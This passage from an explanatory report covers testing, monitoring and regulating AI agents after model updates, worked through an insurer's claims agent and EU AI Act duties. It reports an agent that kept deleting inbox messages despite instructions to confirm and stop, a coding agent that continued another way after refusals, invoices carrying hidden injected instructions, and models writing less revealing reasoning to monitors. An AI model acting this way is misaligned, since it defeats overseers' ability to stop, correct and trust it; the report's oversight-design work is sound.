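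Test cases that never change become less useful over time. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) warns that old cases may not cover new behaviour and that developers can end up designing cases around answers they already know to be good. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) therefore recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. Attacks become outdated especially quickly. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an injection written for one model may fail on another, so a new version can withstand old attacks without being any safer.

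The insurer should run both versions in the same week when comparing them, so that a change in the document reader affects both. It can do this only if its platform lets it choose the model version.

A staged release exposes problems that the test cases missed. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for Claude Code and also plans soak periods, in which a risky change runs for a while in limited use. The insurer could send 5% of its 1,000 monthly claims to a new version and have a handler approve each payment. If the update reduced referrals from 40% to 15%, as in the earlier example, the insurer would probably notice, because it would see about 8 referrals among the 50 claims instead of 20. But the same claims would contain only about two extra bad payments, which could easily be chance.

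Rolling back requires an old version that still runs. A dated model name gives access to one until that version is retired, but an alias does not. Rollback restores only the software, and the payments the agent made and the notes it stored in memory remain. The insurer therefore needs a record of which version handled each claim.

### Telling an update from ordinary variation

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much an update changes an agent's decisions. Their drift statistic is the share of requests whose outcome type changes between one version and the next:

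D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request from the agent's normal work, gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, and gₜ₊₁(x) is the type the next version produces. For the claims agent, the types might be paying the claim, refusing it, asking for documents and referring it to a handler.

Suppose the insurer runs its 500 old claims through both versions and 12 of them change type, so D is 12/500, or 2.4%. Interpreting this figure requires a null test, which measures how often a single version gives different results when run twice on the same claims. Kaplan cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. At 2.8%, two runs of an identical model would produce about 14 changes in 500 claims, so 12 changes are no evidence of an effect. About 22 changes would be suspicious, at two standard deviations above 14. Those rates come from 2023 models and other tasks, so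 the insurer should measure its own by running the old version twice.

The direction of the changes can still matter. If the two versions were identical, a claim would be as likely to move from "refer" to "pay" as the other way. If all 12 moved from "refer" to "pay", chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 2,000 comparisons (2 × ½¹²). The insurer should therefore read the 12 claims before dismissing the changes as chance. Abbas and colleagues intend D as a way to find requests that need inspection, and note that an update's changes may be improvements.

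D also misses changes within a type. When the document reader turned €4.50 into €450, the outcome was "pay" both times. Abbas and colleagues recommend also checking whether answers are correct. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test the statistic on a real update.

Kaplan's work also suggests that a report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed, and that several paraphrases of one question should count as a single case because their answers tend to change together. Averages can also hide a shift. In a preliminary experiment by Kaplan, the overall score for seven traits did not change, although two of the traits had clearly shifted. The insurer should therefore report injury claims, water damage and stolen bicycles separately.

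A badly chosen threshold can raise constant false alarms. In a simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, one common way of setting the threshold flagged roughly 90% of high-risk agents that had not changed. That method estimated normal variation by comparing two large samples, but the live monitor used a smaller and therefore noisier sample.

### Rare failures and the price of finding them

An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fail ten times a day on average. Lowering this upper limit to one failure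 a day would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

The rule holds only if the tests resemble real work and the system stays the same. An update changes the system, so trials of the old version no longer count towards the 3,000. Few deployers would have the resources to repeat the trials after every change. For rare but costly failures, they need fixed limits such as the insurer's payment cap.

Detecting a general decline is cheaper but can still be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, calculates that finding a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario. With 50 scenarios and a price of $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, and at that price the same check would cost about $150. The cost therefore depends heavily on how long and complicated the agent's tasks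 are.

Bhardwaj stops running trials as soon as the evidence is clear, which cut the number of trials by 78% in the experiments, and allows a verdict of "inconclusive" when the evidence is unclear. In one test, comparing how the agent worked, including its use of tools, detected 86% of changes, while comparing pass-or-fail results detected none. Bhardwaj also runs some checks on stored records at no extra model cost. For an update, however, those records have to come from the new version, because records from the old version cannot show what the new one would do.

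Small declines are much harder to detect, because the number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the drop. Detecting a three-point drop would take about 1,100 trials per scenario. A deployer with 100 trials would probably have missed the 3% drop that followed Claude Code's length limits. It makes more sense for the provider to run these large tests once for all its customers, while each deployer looks for bigger changes in its own work, such as a collapse in referrals.

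### Release gates, risk scores and suspension

A release gate blocks a new version unless it meets certain thresholds. Chishti and colleagues base theirs on a "production contract", which lists what the deployer will not tolerate. A company that uses a model to write software might require a pass rate above 95% on database code, correct formatting in every case and no security violations. The gate checks each category separately, so better database code cannot compensate for broken formatting. Their small trial on Claude models showed that testing by category can reveal such problems, but they chose the thresholds by intuition. They ran each prompt at most five times, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

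Maiorano has used a gate for longer, on a marketing assistant under development. The targets included succeeding in 80% of tasks, passing 95% of safety tests and citing sources in 80% of the answers that needed them. The gate promoted a version that met every target, rejected one that fell below 70% of any target, and held the rest for engineers to examine. Over four weeks, 38 test runs covered more than 20 internal releases. The gate rejected two versions, both because of missing sources, and would have promoted them if citing sources had not been a target.

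The choice of measures therefore mattered greatly. An AI judge reading 60 of the answers agreed with the gate only slightly more than chance (a score of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge could not detect slow responses or requests sent to the wrong component, but it found poor content that the gate had missed. The study covers one developer's changes to its own product before release, so it offers little evidence about updates from an outside provider. A 95% safety target would also be far too low for an agent that moves money.

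Deliberately damaging a prompt gives a clearer test, since the researchers know what the gate should detect. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), removing key safety rules from a prompt reduced policy compliance by 97 and 93 percentage points on two sets of 60 support tickets. The gate blocked the change in both cases, as almost any gate would have. It also blocked a subtler change that reduced compliance by two points on one set, or about one ticket in 60. The gate may be sensitive to small drops, or it may block harmless changes as well. Repeated runs of the undamaged prompt would help to show which.

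NVIDIA's approach scores risk at points inside the agent's workflow. Ghosh and colleagues define an attack scenario, introduce the attack at a chosen point and measure its effect at later points on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attack fails, they can see which component stopped it. Testing a component directly also keeps its score comparable when an earlier component changes, which helps in tracking an agent across versions. They tested 22 scenarios on NVIDIA's research assistant, with 21 attacks per scenario and five runs per attack, for a total of 2,310 runs. Their trial was larger than that of Chishti and colleagues, but the assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps and does not choose its own tools, so the results may not apply to an agent like the insurer's.

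Narayanan and Nagaraj propose the strictest rule. When a provider changes the model version, the deployer must immediately suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and reinstate the agent only after it passes a full new validation. For the riskiest agents, that validation includes at least 500 samples of the agent's written reasoning. Agents in the two upper risk tiers get no waivers. Their simulation of 17 synthetic agents tested other parts of the framework. When one agent failed, the system correctly blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. They did not simulate suspension after a version change, so the benefits and drawbacks of that step remain unknown.

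Suspending the agent has a clear advantage when a deployer discovers a change that has already taken effect, because the deployer cannot know which past results still apply. It makes less sense for a new dated model version, which the deployer can test while the old one continues to work. It would also disrupt anyone using an alias such as chat-latest, because the agent would stop every time the model behind the name changed. For the insurer, requiring a handler to approve every payment would give much of the same protection and keep claims moving.

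### When a security patch cannot wait

All these proposals delay updates, which is dangerous when an update closes a security hole. In November 2026, organisations had to choose between updating quickly and waiting with ordinary software. In the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that AI had helped to find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a language that runs websites around the world. Urgent calls to update followed, and the updates caused limited outages and delays. On 17 November, US authorities also urged organisations to install a fix for a Java flaw that a startup had found with the help of AI.

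An internal network of the National Security Agency went offline the same day. The agency attributed the outage to scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to "come back up" as expected. Other outages that month hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between them. The reporting supports only the claim that hurried patches can break conventional software, which is easier to test than an agent.

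Taking more time does not guarantee safety either. Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun deploying in the summer.

The deployer has to compare the risk of leaving a flaw open while it tests a patch with the risk of installing the patch untested. Suppose a flaw in the insurer's document reader gives attackers a 1% chance each day of causing a €200,000 loss, and full testing takes seven days. The expected loss from waiting is about €14,000. If the untested patch has a 5% chance of causing €12,000 in wrong payments before anyone notices, the expected loss from installing it at once is €600, so the insurer should patch immediately. If attackers could reach the flaw only from inside the company, the daily risk might be a hundred times smaller. The expected loss from waiting would then be about €140, and testing first would be better.

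The insurer can also make quick patching safer. It can install the fix after a short test on its most important cases, then send all payments to handlers for a few days while it completes the full tests. A rule that suspends the agent after every update would give staff a reason to postpone patches, because each one would stop the service.

Providers face a similar conflict. Advance notice helps customers prepare tests, but a detailed notice about a weak safety filter helps attackers. A provider can reasonably withhold the details until the fix is in place, as long as it then tells customers what changed. It should also, where possible, release security fixes separately from changes in behaviour. If the fix for the document reader is bundled with a new way of reading amounts, the insurer cannot get the fix without accepting a change it has not tested.

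## Dynamic oversight while agents run

Dynamic oversight is supervision whose strictness changes with the agent's current behaviour, permissions and risk. A simple example is sending every payment to a handler for a few days after a patch, then relaxing the rule. Under fixed human approval, the same actions always wait for a person. The insurer's €500 limit is a fixed rule because it applies in the same way whether or not a fraud is under way. Auditors examine the records afterwards, when the money may already have gone.

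The insurer would still want a fixed limit, which holds even when the monitoring fails, and an audit, which can uncover slow losses that looked normal on any single day. Dynamic oversight covers the time between setting the limit and doing the audit, while somebody can still stop the agent or undo what it did.

### From authorisation to rollback

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking an agent's authorisation at every action. A central service decides on each request using the permissions that apply at that moment, and issues credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. If the deployer removes a permission, the agent loses it at its next action.

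They also recommend graduated autonomy. The deployer starts an agent with narrow access, widens it as evidence of good performance accumulates (partly from the tests in the previous section), and narrows it again after failures. Between those decisions, automatic rules can cut the agent's permissions as soon as its behaviour departs from the usual pattern. Uncertain cases are escalated to a human reviewer. A halt stops the agent altogether, and a rollback returns it to an earlier state.

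These controls have to run in software that the agent cannot change, because an agent may not follow written instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

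Suppose the claims agent requests a €480 payment to a plumbing firm for a burst pipe. The payment service checks that the claim is open, that the policy covers it and that the amount is below the limit. It also looks up the agent's current level of autonomy. The agent has made few errors in recent samples, so the insurer lets it pay such claims without human approval.

A monitor then compares the request with the agent's usual pattern. This would be the ninth payment of €480 to the firm that day, on nine different policies, and the agent has never before paid one firm more than twice in a day. An automatic rule stops the agent from making payments without approval, though it can still read claims and write to policyholders. The request goes to a handler, who sees the nine claims side by side, finds the same photograph of a burst pipe in all of them, and halts the agent.

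Rollback is harder because the insurer can cancel only three of the eight earlier payments. It holds the agent's payments for two hours before releasing them to the bank, and the other five, worth €2,400, have already been released, so it has to ask for the money back. The insurer also deletes a note in the agent's memory that the firm's invoices have always been in order. Once it has fixed the weakness, it lets the agent pay up to €200 on its own, and later raises the limit back to €500 if handlers find no more errors.

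Without the two-hour hold, the halt would have saved only the last €480. A deployer can therefore improve oversight by making actions reversible for a while, even if it doesn't detect problems any faster.

CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for building the override and the deploying organisation accountable for the rules and training that go with it. The insurer holds both roles but depends on its suppliers to restore the agent's memory or an earlier model.

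### Five tiers of intervention

CoSAI's example of an intervention scheme has five tiers:

| Tier | Trigger | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | No set time | Automated |
| T2: active redirection | Agent approaches a boundary | Within 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3: pause and review | Breach of policy | Within 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
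| T4: immediate halt | Safety violation | Within 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5: emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediately | Head of information security or another executive |

A person on duty can meet the five-minute target if alerts are rare, but the one-minute target requires someone already watching. A week has 168 hours, so covering one desk around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even before allowing for holidays and illness. Nobody can reliably read an alert, understand it and decide what to do in ten seconds, and an incident commander may be asleep when the alert arrives.

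The scheme therefore gives the least time to the people who are hardest to reach. It makes more sense if software carries out the two highest tiers. The incident commander would keep authority by approving the conditions for a halt in advance and deciding afterwards when the agent may resume, but would not have to react within seconds.

False alarms will trigger some automatic halts. For the insurer, this means a few policyholders wait longer for their money. An agent halfway through moving a database could do more damage by stopping than by finishing, so its designers have to define a point where it can stop safely.

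The time available also depends on how fast the agent works:

possible loss before a halt = actions per minute × minutes × loss per action

If the claims agent worked through a backlog at 60 payments a minute, taking five minutes to respond could cost up to 60 × 5 × €500 = €150,000, and taking ten seconds could cost up to €5,000. With a cap of one payment a minute, taking five minutes would cost at most €2,500. The Australian guidance recommends limiting agents' rate of work, partly to interrupt malicious workflows. Rate limits also give human supervisors time to respond, which is cheaper than hiring people to watch a faster agent.

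Before anybody can intervene, the deployer needs records of what the agent is doing. CoSAI's telemetry list (the data that a running agent should report) has six entries:

- the agent's identity and the context of the session
- each call to a tool, with its parameters
- the model's reasoning, if available
- messages between agents
- occasions when a human overrode the agent
- attempts to cross a boundary

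The list does not explicitly mention the versions of the model, harness and tools, which the insurer needs to connect a change in behaviour with an update. It also leaves out the result of each action, such as whether a bank later returned a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may work outside the system's monitoring boundary, so some results will be hard to obtain. They also advise keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs, so that a compromised agent cannot hide what it did.

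### What each party can see

The insurer caught the plumbing fraud because it could connect payments with policies. The model provider would have seen the same work as nine ordinary requests, possibly with nothing to link them. The insurer also learns about the consequences, for example when a policyholder complains or a bank reports an account as fraudulent.

The model provider has the advantage of serving many customers. If a fraudster sent an invoice with the same hidden instruction to ten insurers, each might see a single odd claim. A provider that served all ten could find the instruction in all their requests if it kept and searched the text. It may also hold fuller records of the model's reasoning than the agent displays. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the displayed reasoning is not necessarily the model's full chain of thought, the text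 in which it works through a problem. The agent-platform provider can follow the agent's steps and tool calls in order, but it may not know whether a payment was correct.

CoSAI's scheme sets response times for staff who supervise the agent, but none for messages between companies. The times below are suggestions based on how quickly the harm could spread.

| Information | From | To | How fast | What to withhold |
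|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's monitoring has stopped a task | Model provider | Platform and deployer | Within seconds, automatically | Details that would help an attacker avoid detection |
| An attack that has reached several customers | Model provider | Platforms and deployers | Within an hour | Other customers' names and data |
| Reasoning and tool records for a disputed action | Model or platform provider | Deployer's investigators | Within a day | Other customers' data |
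| A confirmed harmful action, with its time, request number and model version | Deployer | Platform and model provider | Within an hour if others may be at risk, otherwise within a day | Policyholders' names and medical details |
| A planned increase in the agent's permissions | Deployer | Platform provider | Before the change | Business details that do not affect the risk |

Messages between the insurer and the model provider have to pass through the platform. If staff there forward warnings by hand, a one-hour target is unrealistic at night. An automatic channel would solve this for warnings in a standard format, but a person would still have to judge unusual ones.

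Privacy limits what the parties can exchange. Jenkins and colleagues write that investigators need detailed records to trace an error, but keeping those records is itself a form of surveillance. An agent that handles medical information needs an audit trail, which may contain intimate details about patients. Confidentiality also limits what companies can share, since a provider cannot show one insurer another insurer's claims and may also want to keep its model's reasoning secret from competitors.

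Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, role-based access, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. The insurer could first send the provider only the request number and a description of the error. If that was not enough, a named investigator could see the invoice with the personal details removed. The provider could share a fingerprint of a malicious instruction, which other insurers could match against their own files without seeing whose claim it came from. A fingerprint of the exact text fails once the attacker changes a word, so some warnings will have to describe the method of attack.

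These arrangements work only if the data still exists. CoSAI asks the deploying organisation to decide how long to keep session logs, and the platform provider to supply the settings. If the platform deletes its records after a week and the policyholder complains after a month, the insurer cannot reconstruct what the agent did.

### How well people supervise agents

Companies want both automatic controls and human supervision. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), Elsayed and Jones of the governance company Credo AI interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 370 executives involved in decisions about AI governance. Of the executives, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of clear audit trails. 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as "highly critical", but this figure excludes "critical" ratings,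 so it cannot be compared directly with the other two.

The practitioners wanted records of an agent's decisions, including its reasoning and tool calls, and of the permissions active at the time. They also wanted a "kill switch", but found it difficult to oversee every agent. The study did not measure how well they supervise agents.

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners what they do when an agent requests permission. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

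These are self-reports from volunteers, and people may overestimate their own care. Anthropic has measured performance more directly in an experiment. According to the developer site Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

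This decline is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which commands people should have refused.

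Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, and it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, and a deployer needs fixed limits to contain those. Hyrax reports that auto mode remains optional for enterprise and API customers, so they have to decide whether to use it.

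The insurer earlier relied on handlers, who had to approve every payment, to refuse all of the roughly 40 bad ones a month. The results make this safeguard look weaker. If handlers caught only 13.6% of the bad payments, they would stop about five a month. Experienced claims handlers may do much better with invoices than testers did with computer commands, but the insurer should check by adding known bad claims to the queue.

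### Whether fewer approvals work better

A common response to approval fatigue is to ask people for approval less often, and only for decisions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It argues that a guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can produce a worse outcome than one that sends five, because the reviewer starts to approve without looking. The results come from a model of human fatigue, not a trial with real reviewers.

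Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users seem to read plans more carefully, although they may often reject a plan because they want a different design, not because of safety concerns.

Yan's experiment tests the reply more directly and gives less encouraging results. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. A third set four standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private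 data.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The AI reviewer sent all seven unrequested actions to participants for approval, so that group should have refused seven of its ten prompts. Participants still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions. They did no better than the group that answered 18 prompts, which suggests that asking at the right moments is not enough.

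The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the group using them had a blocking rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules only postponed the decision. The approval rate was higher partly because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment.

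Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's experiment were harmless. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many would probably have been glad of it. Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers, who faced technical commands and longer sessions. This may be partly because Yan's experiment was too short to produce much fatigue and its prompts described each action in plain language. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an organisation that judges its oversight by asking supervisors how confident they feel could be misled.

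Users also need better information to make better approval decisions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The reports include only failures, so they cannot show how often approval works.

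*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the point that in tasks with several steps, a problem is sometimes not visible in a single action. The ninth payment to the plumbing firm looked fine on its own, and a handler who saw only "Pay €480?" would probably have approved it. If the screen had shown all nine claims, the same handler could have recognised the fraud. Salerno and colleagues also want prompts to show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it cannot. For the insurer, a payment still within its two-hour hold would need less attention than one that leaves immediately.

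A refusal also needs a clear scope. One of their interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. So if a handler refuses to pay a claim, the insurer's payment service should block every payment on that claim. Otherwise, the agent might try again with two payments of €240.

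Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a person wants, because they may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Under graduated autonomy, if the insurer widened the agent's permissions because handlers had approved its last 500 payments, it might be relying on approvals given out of fatigue. It should base the decision on payments that somebody has checked independently.

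### Relying on visible reasoning

Many human and automated supervisors read the reasoning that an agent displays. Practitioners interviewed by Elsayed and Jones called these records a "gold-mine" for finding faults. However, 42.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes skipped the reasoning or read less of it because of limited time, fatigue or too much information. Jenkins and colleagues add that an agent's confident account of its own work can lead people to trust it too readily.

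Models' written reasoning may also become less useful for oversight. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening. At OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Better basic training helps models solve problems without writing out the steps, and some later training increases their ability to control what they write.

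A model update that improves the agent's work could therefore weaken the deployer's oversight. For example, the insurer's monitor might flag any payment where the agent's reasoning mentions a missing receipt. If the new model detects missing receipts but no longer mentions them in its reasoning, the alerts will stop, and the insurer may conclude that there are fewer problems.

The insurer can still check the reasoning for warnings, but clean reasoning does not prove that a payment is sound, which is another reason for the payment system to check for receipts itself. After each model update, the insurer can count how many of the old frauds in its regression set the monitor catches. If the number falls, handlers should review more of the agent's payments until the insurer repairs the monitor.

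## Regulatory duties when a system is updated or modified

The EU AI Act does not currently require the insurer to retest its monitor after a model update, and may never require it for the claims agent. The Act's strictest duties apply only to particular uses of AI, which do not include settling household claims. Where those duties apply, they depend on a company's legal role, which can change when the company modifies a system.

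### Roles under the AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of general-purpose AI models, because they train models that can do many kinds of work. A system provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

The insurer built the claims agent for its own use, so it is both system provider and deployer. If it had bought a finished agent, it would be only a deployer. The supplier of its document reader is neither. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies supplying tools to agents fall outside the Act's main categories, so contracts are the main way to govern them.

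Most agents count as AI systems, but that status alone brings few duties. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, most AI systems pose limited or no risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, such as software for robot-assisted surgery. It can also be high-risk because its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and education. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it would not apply to an agent that pays claims for burst pipes unless the insurer also let that agent set health premiums.

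General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers do not know what customers will use them for. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material suggests that such uses are feasible. Ordinary AI systems can also be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

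Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. The personnel department then starts using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Staff still rank the candidates themselves, so it is unclear whether the company has put the assistant to a high-risk use. An agent could also start doing such work without anyone assigning it. Schnurr doubts that the Act suits systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a decision to deploy them.

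### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

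| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and most bans on particular practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules that apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems listed in Annex III (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

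Few obligations under the Act therefore apply to the claims agent today. The insurer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and it must design the agent so that policyholders know they are dealing with a machine. The model provider already has legal duties, which the Commission can now enforce.

Despite the delay, by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so a critic who thinks it demands too little would draw a different lesson from the delay.

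Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally stays outside them until its design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and never changes its design could avoid the new duties, while a competitor that significantly improves the design of an identical product could become subject to them. Few agents will stay unchanged for long, so the exemption should matter less for them than for older software, but it still gives vendors a reason to describe large updates as small ones.

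### Duties that continue after launch

Once the high-risk rules apply, five articles will govern most work after launch. Model providers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have a separate commitment, which already applies.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What continues after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | System provider | Reviewing and updating the risk assessment throughout the system's life |
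| Article 14 | System provider | Ensuring that people can understand, override and stop the system while it is in use |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions, assigning competent supervisors, monitoring the system and keeping logs |
| Article 72 | System provider | Collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use |
| Article 73 | System provider | Reporting and investigating serious incidents |
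| Commitment 3 of the Code | Model providers that signed | Analysing systemic risks, including after release |

These duties are meant to form a loop. The deployer sees a fault and reports it, and the provider combines the report with others under Article 72, updates its risk assessment under Article 9 and changes the system. The loop depends heavily on the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, to tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend its use. The deployer must also report a serious incident to the provider immediately and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

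Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, so they do not have to run two systems of control. However, those rules may not require anyone to watch for changes in how a model makes decisions.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system for as long as it is in use, so a stop button in the original design is not enough. If a new model's reasoning text no longer includes missing receipts, a supervisor who relied on that text can no longer do the job, even though every button still works. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet this requirement for agents, which may act too fast for people to follow and may take steps that nobody can reverse. The insurer's two-hour hold on payments partly addresses these problems.

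Article 73 covers only serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report one. The 40 bad payments a month in the earlier example would probably not qualify, because each is small and the insurer bears the loss. A recruitment agent that began rejecting older applicants might qualify, but its provider would first have to link the rejections to the system. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this link to be hard to establish when the model, the tools and the deployer's settings all contributed.

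The monitoring plan under Article 72 also lacks detail so far. The Omnibus text published by the Council of the EU gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

### Commitment 3 of the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the products built on a model. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, twenty-four model providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

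Under Commitment 3, the provider analyses each risk it has identified. It gathers information that does not depend on the particular model, such as incident reports. It also tests the model, works through scenarios in which the model could cause harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It continues to monitor the model after release. Commitment 4 requires the provider to decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If they are not, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the analysis.

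This part of EU law is the best suited to agents that keep changing. It requires providers to test models with tools and supporting software, which can reveal behaviour that tests using single questions would miss. For instance, a provider might give the model a long task, such as handling customers' requests, and watch what it does as conditions change.

However, the Code is aimed at much larger harms than the insurer's. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. An update that makes a model less likely to query an invoice could rightly pass all these assessments and still cost the insurer €12,000 a month.

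Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but a regulator does not have to presume that they comply. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament's timeline, however, only harmonised standards carry that presumption, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

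All providers of general-purpose models, whether or not they signed, must give companies that build on their models a good understanding of what the models can and cannot do. This duty may be more useful to the insurer, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that a provider could satisfy it with general caveats, and that the Act gives system providers few ways to demand more.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

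A company can take on a provider's duties without selling anything. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

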